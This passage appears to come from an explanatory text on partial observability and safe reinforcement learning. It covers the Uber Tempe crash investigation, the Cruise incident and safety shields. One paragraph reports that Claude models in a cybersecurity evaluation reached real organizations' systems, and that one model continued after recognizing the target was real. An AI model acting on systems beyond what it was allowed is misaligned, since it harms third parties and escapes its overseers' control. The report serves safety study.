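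LEEP, using four policies, was tested on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, it scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and about the same in the fourth, averaged over five runs. On a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it started with. LEEP avoided this decline. The theory behind LEEP assumes memoryless policies, so LEEP can hedge between possible actions but does not by itself teach an agent to rule out those that have failed.

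LEEP would probably not stop the agent from following the wrong guide. Every subset of the training levels contains only good guides, so all the policies would learn to follow. Shah and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, in which an agent keeps several policies that fit its training and asks a human when they disagree. This has the same weakness, because both methods need at least one policy that has learned not to always follow the guide. Shah and colleagues add that their safeguard may make the agent too cautious.

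An agent may also be unable to observe whether its setting is real or a test. A language-model agent's memory is mainly its context, the text of its instructions and what has happened so far, and a false statement there can affect how it interprets everything it finds. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models reached the systems of three real organizations because of a misconfiguration. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the systems as part of the exercise. False belief doesn't explain all of their behaviour, because by Anthropic's account one model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway, while another stopped when it realized this.

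## The Tempe crash and a vehicle that dropped an object's history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's engineers had built its perception and tracking software by hand rather than training a recurrent policy by reward. The crash is relevant because investigators documented, to a tenth of a second, how a wrong estimate of hidden state contributed to a death. The sensors could measure the woman's position, but the software had to infer where she was going from successive measurements.

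The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that examines transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the vehicle, its operator and the company. Its shorter *Vehicle Automation Report* focuses on the software.

### From first detection to impact

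Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour, with one operator in the driver's seat. The woman came from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. She had to cross two turn lanes and the left through lane to reach the car's lane.

The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was.

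| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Standing still after each switch, along the left lane when the label lasted |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
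| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

(The text of the *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the first label as "other", but its own table and the final report both give "vehicle".)

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path, either standing still in the next lane or travelling along it. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer right around her because it classified her as stationary, although she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds, this plan no longer worked, and the software detected that a collision was imminent. It still did not predict that she would keep crossing. Because she was now in the car's lane, it predicted the path of a bicycle in that lane.

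### What happened to the tracking history

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. This left it with a single position and, as with one frame of Pong, no information about velocity. When the lidar first detected the woman, the software likewise treated her as a new object of unknown velocity, even though the radar had estimated her speed 0.4 seconds earlier.

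By a rough calculation, a straight line through two of the woman's discarded positions would have predicted the conflict while the car was still some 240 feet away. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her, and she had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact. Going by the widths in the final report, that lane began about 20 feet from the median, so she had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in 2.3 seconds and enter the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. In the log, she is first partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

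Keeping the history might not have been enough, though. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had about a second of usable history. The woman would have walked about 6 feet sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a path along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal of following the lane than to her actual movement.

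The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian. In the crash, it never labelled the victim as one. The NTSB considered people crossing between intersections a risk that Uber should have anticipated, since its operators regularly encountered them and trained for it.

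An object's type and its motion are separate questions, so a new label shouldn't erase the evidence about how the object moves. A belief update would keep that evidence and add the new label to it. In an LSTM, the software's rule would correspond to a forget gate that drops to 0 whenever the label changes.

The discarded movement could also have improved the labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensor data give an object a 0.6 probability of being a vehicle, 0.3 of being a ridden bicycle and 0.1 of being a person on foot. It then moves sideways across a lane at walking pace, which vehicles do 1% of the time, bicycles 5% and people on foot 50%. Multiplying each probability by the matching percentage and rescaling gives 0.08, 0.21 and 0.70. A person on foot is now the most likely explanation instead of the least, even though the image of the object is no clearer.

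### Why the car did not brake

When the software detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had limited automatic braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software treated the situation as an emergency and delayed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

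After the delay, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Besides the delay, the design limited how quickly braking force could build up. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Based on the recorded speeds, immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 35 miles per hour. The faster build-up that Uber adopted later would have reduced it to roughly 23 miles per hour. Because its earlier predictions were wrong, the software recognised the danger only after most of the time for stopping had passed.

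The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

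The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond. The investigators linked this lapse to automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

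They also found that Uber's weak safety culture had contributed. The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests also contributed, as did the woman's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. The wrong state estimate was one cause among several, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe.

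### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, at no more than 25 miles per hour. When an object's label changes, the new software keeps the object's earlier positions and uses them together with the goals that fit the new label. It also treats crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. These changes address separate faults, but keeping the history may help little without the new goal, because a record of a pedestrian moving sideways is useful only if the software can predict that the movement will continue.

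Uber also removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

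When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time, early enough to prevent the crash. The new version also contained other improvements, so this test, which Uber ran itself, doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Measuring that contribution would have required a version that differed from the original only in keeping the history.

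### Acting on the likeliest state or on the belief

A correct belief is of little use if the car acts only on the most likely possibility. Suppose the software gives a 70% probability that an object in the next lane is standing still and a 30% probability that it is a pedestrian crossing. These numbers don't come from the crash. Suppose also that braking carries a penalty of 1 for delay and discomfort, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and braking now is certain to prevent a collision.

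| Action | Cost if static (70%) | Cost if crossing (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Brake | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A car that acts on the likeliest state looks only at the "static" column, where driving on costs nothing, so it drives on. A car that acts on the belief compares the expected costs and brakes. In general, if p is the probability of a crossing, c the cost of braking and C the cost of a collision, it should brake when

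p · C > c

With these costs, the car should brake as soon as p exceeds 0.001, but a car that acts on the most likely state waits until p exceeds 0.5.

A threshold of one in a thousand might make a car brake for almost everything near the road, and unnecessary braking is dangerous too. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. If the penalty for a sudden stop is 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5%, but the car in the example should still brake. It could also start by slowing gently, which has a smaller penalty and gives it a chance to gather more evidence, as listening does in the tiger problem.

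According to the NTSB reports, Uber's software generated several possible trajectories for each object, but the reports give no probabilities, so we can't tell how it weighed them. Its plan 1.5 seconds before impact still shows the danger of relying on one explanation. Steering right is sensible if the object is stationary, but it takes the car towards where a crossing pedestrian is heading.

Acting on the belief helps only if the belief includes the dangerous possibility. If the software does not allow for an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle crossing the lanes on foot, then p is zero, and no collision penalty, however large, will make the car brake.

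### A stopped car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her beneath it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, found that the car moved about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour in the process. Cruise explained in its recall filing with the federal road safety regulator that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had therefore tried to leave the traffic lane.

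The Uber car failed to predict a collision, while the Cruise car detected one but misclassified it. Both cases involve a similar weighing of harms, though. A stationary car may block traffic for a few minutes, but moving could kill someone underneath, so even a small chance that someone is there should keep the car still until someone has checked.

### Shields that cover every possible state

An engineer can build this caution into a separate program, called a shield, which blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning. Theirs keeps track of the set B of all states the environment could be in, without their probabilities. After action a and observation o, the new set is

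B′ = {s′ : T(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′) > 0}

This is the belief update with every probability reduced to "possible" or "impossible", so the designer needs to know which transitions can happen, but not how likely they are.

The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent will still have a way to avoid every forbidden state for certain and eventually reach the goal with probability 1. If a crossing pedestrian is among the possible states and driving on would make a collision unavoidable, the shield blocks driving on, whether the probability of a crossing is 30% or 0.3%.

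Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six small grid tasks, such as crossing a field of traps with an uncertain starting position or escaping from a faster robot. The table shows how often agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, broke the safety rule. The counts during learning are averages across the six tasks over 5,000 episodes, and each episode can have at most one violation.

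| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros confirm a mathematical guarantee, so they would hold for any learning algorithm as long as the model is right. The last two rows show more about learning. Agents that lost the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes often made mistakes it had prevented. When the shield was phased out gradually, agents encountered the penalties a few at a time and learned to avoid most of the forbidden states themselves.

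Without the shield, giving an agent the set of possible states helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices. An agent can know where it might be before it has learned which actions are dangerous there.

The shield also made learning faster on most tasks. In the field of traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it found the exit after about 47 steps, so it received rewards much earlier. The benefit was small in the task with the faster robot, where the shield rarely blocked anything and a random agent still escaped only 8% of the time.

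### What a shield needs to know

The shield's guarantee depends on the designer's list of possible transitions. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of forbidden states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. Uber's software omitted an important one because it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. A shield built on the same assumption could have let the car drive on, so the designer has to account for jaywalkers with or without a shield.

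A shield that ignores probabilities can also be too cautious to be useful. In the tiger problem, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, so no number of sounds from the left can rule out a tiger on the right. After five more sounds from the left than from the right, the probability that the tiger is on the right is below 0.02%, but such a shield would still block both doors. On a real road, almost any object could conceivably move into the car's path, so the same rule might prevent the car from driving at all.

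Computing the shield can also take a long time. An environment with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of states, which for 101 states is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, although algorithms don't need to list them all. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu measured the computation time for larger and larger fields of traps in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025). It was 18 seconds with 65 states, 10 minutes with 101 and an hour and three quarters with 257, and the computation ran out of time with 401.

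The paper's solution is to divide the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. The agent may take only actions that every shield allows. This cut the time for the 401-state problem to 27 minutes. The paper reports that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger, but its timing results suggest a smaller gain where they allow a comparison. In a task about intercepting another robot, the largest solvable environment grew about fivefold, from 9,690 states to 49,235. Both are far fewer states than a car would need to describe a busy street.

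### Shields that use uncertain probabilities

The alternative is to let the shield use probabilities but allow for engineers knowing them only approximately. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the designer knows exactly how the system moves but has to estimate from labelled data how often its perception is wrong. It replaces each observation probability O(o | s) with an interval that should contain the true value. The same history then fits a range of beliefs, and the shield allows an action only if it is probably safe under all of them.

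One of their examples has two states that never change, and an action that is safe only in state 1. The current belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent makes an observation whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1 and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The lowest belief consistent with these ranges is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87

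If the designer requires a 60% probability of safety, the shield blocks the action, even though the belief could be as high as 0.87. The shield of Carr and colleagues would also block it, but would keep blocking it after any number of favourable observations, because state 2 would remain possible.

The intervals narrow as the amount of data grows. If the perception system correctly labels ten out of ten recordings of people pushing bicycles at night, Scarbro and Mangal's statistical method still gives a 95% interval for the error rate that extends to 31%. After 1,000 recordings without an error, the interval extends to only about 0.4%. A shield of this kind is therefore most cautious about situations that are rare in the data. But the recordings have to resemble what the system will meet on the road, and the intervals can't account for a kind of situation that the designer left out of the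 model.

An ordinary belief update also assumes that, given the state, each observation is independent of the others. If something about an object makes the software mislabel it in frame after frame, the update counts one mistake many times and produces a very confident belief. Scarbro and Mangal's method lets the error rates vary within their intervals at every step, which offers some protection if the intervals are wide enough to include the error rate for such an object.

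The more reliable version of their shield takes a lot of computation because it solves a set of optimisation problems after every observation. It worked on smaller models but not on the largest ones they tried. A faster version checks a sample of the possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all, and lacks the same guarantee. Even the full guarantee is probabilistic, covers a limited number of steps, and can fail if the data happened to be unrepresentative.

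*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) also aims for probabilistic safety over a limited number of steps. Conformal methods have a perception system output a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal warn that this probability may be wrong once a new policy takes the agent to states unlike those in the data. They avoid this particular problem in their own intervals by estimating the error rate separately for each state.

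Other researchers build safety into learning by limiting the expected harm an agent may cause while it maximises reward. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) studies such agents when they use only a short stretch of their history. A policy can satisfy the limit in this simplified problem and still violate it in the real one, because the simplified problem leaves out information from older observations. The paper proves bounds on the average violation, provided that the influence of old information on the agent's belief fades over time. These bounds offer weaker protection than a shield that checks every action, since a single fatal collision in many thousands of trips could still fall within them.
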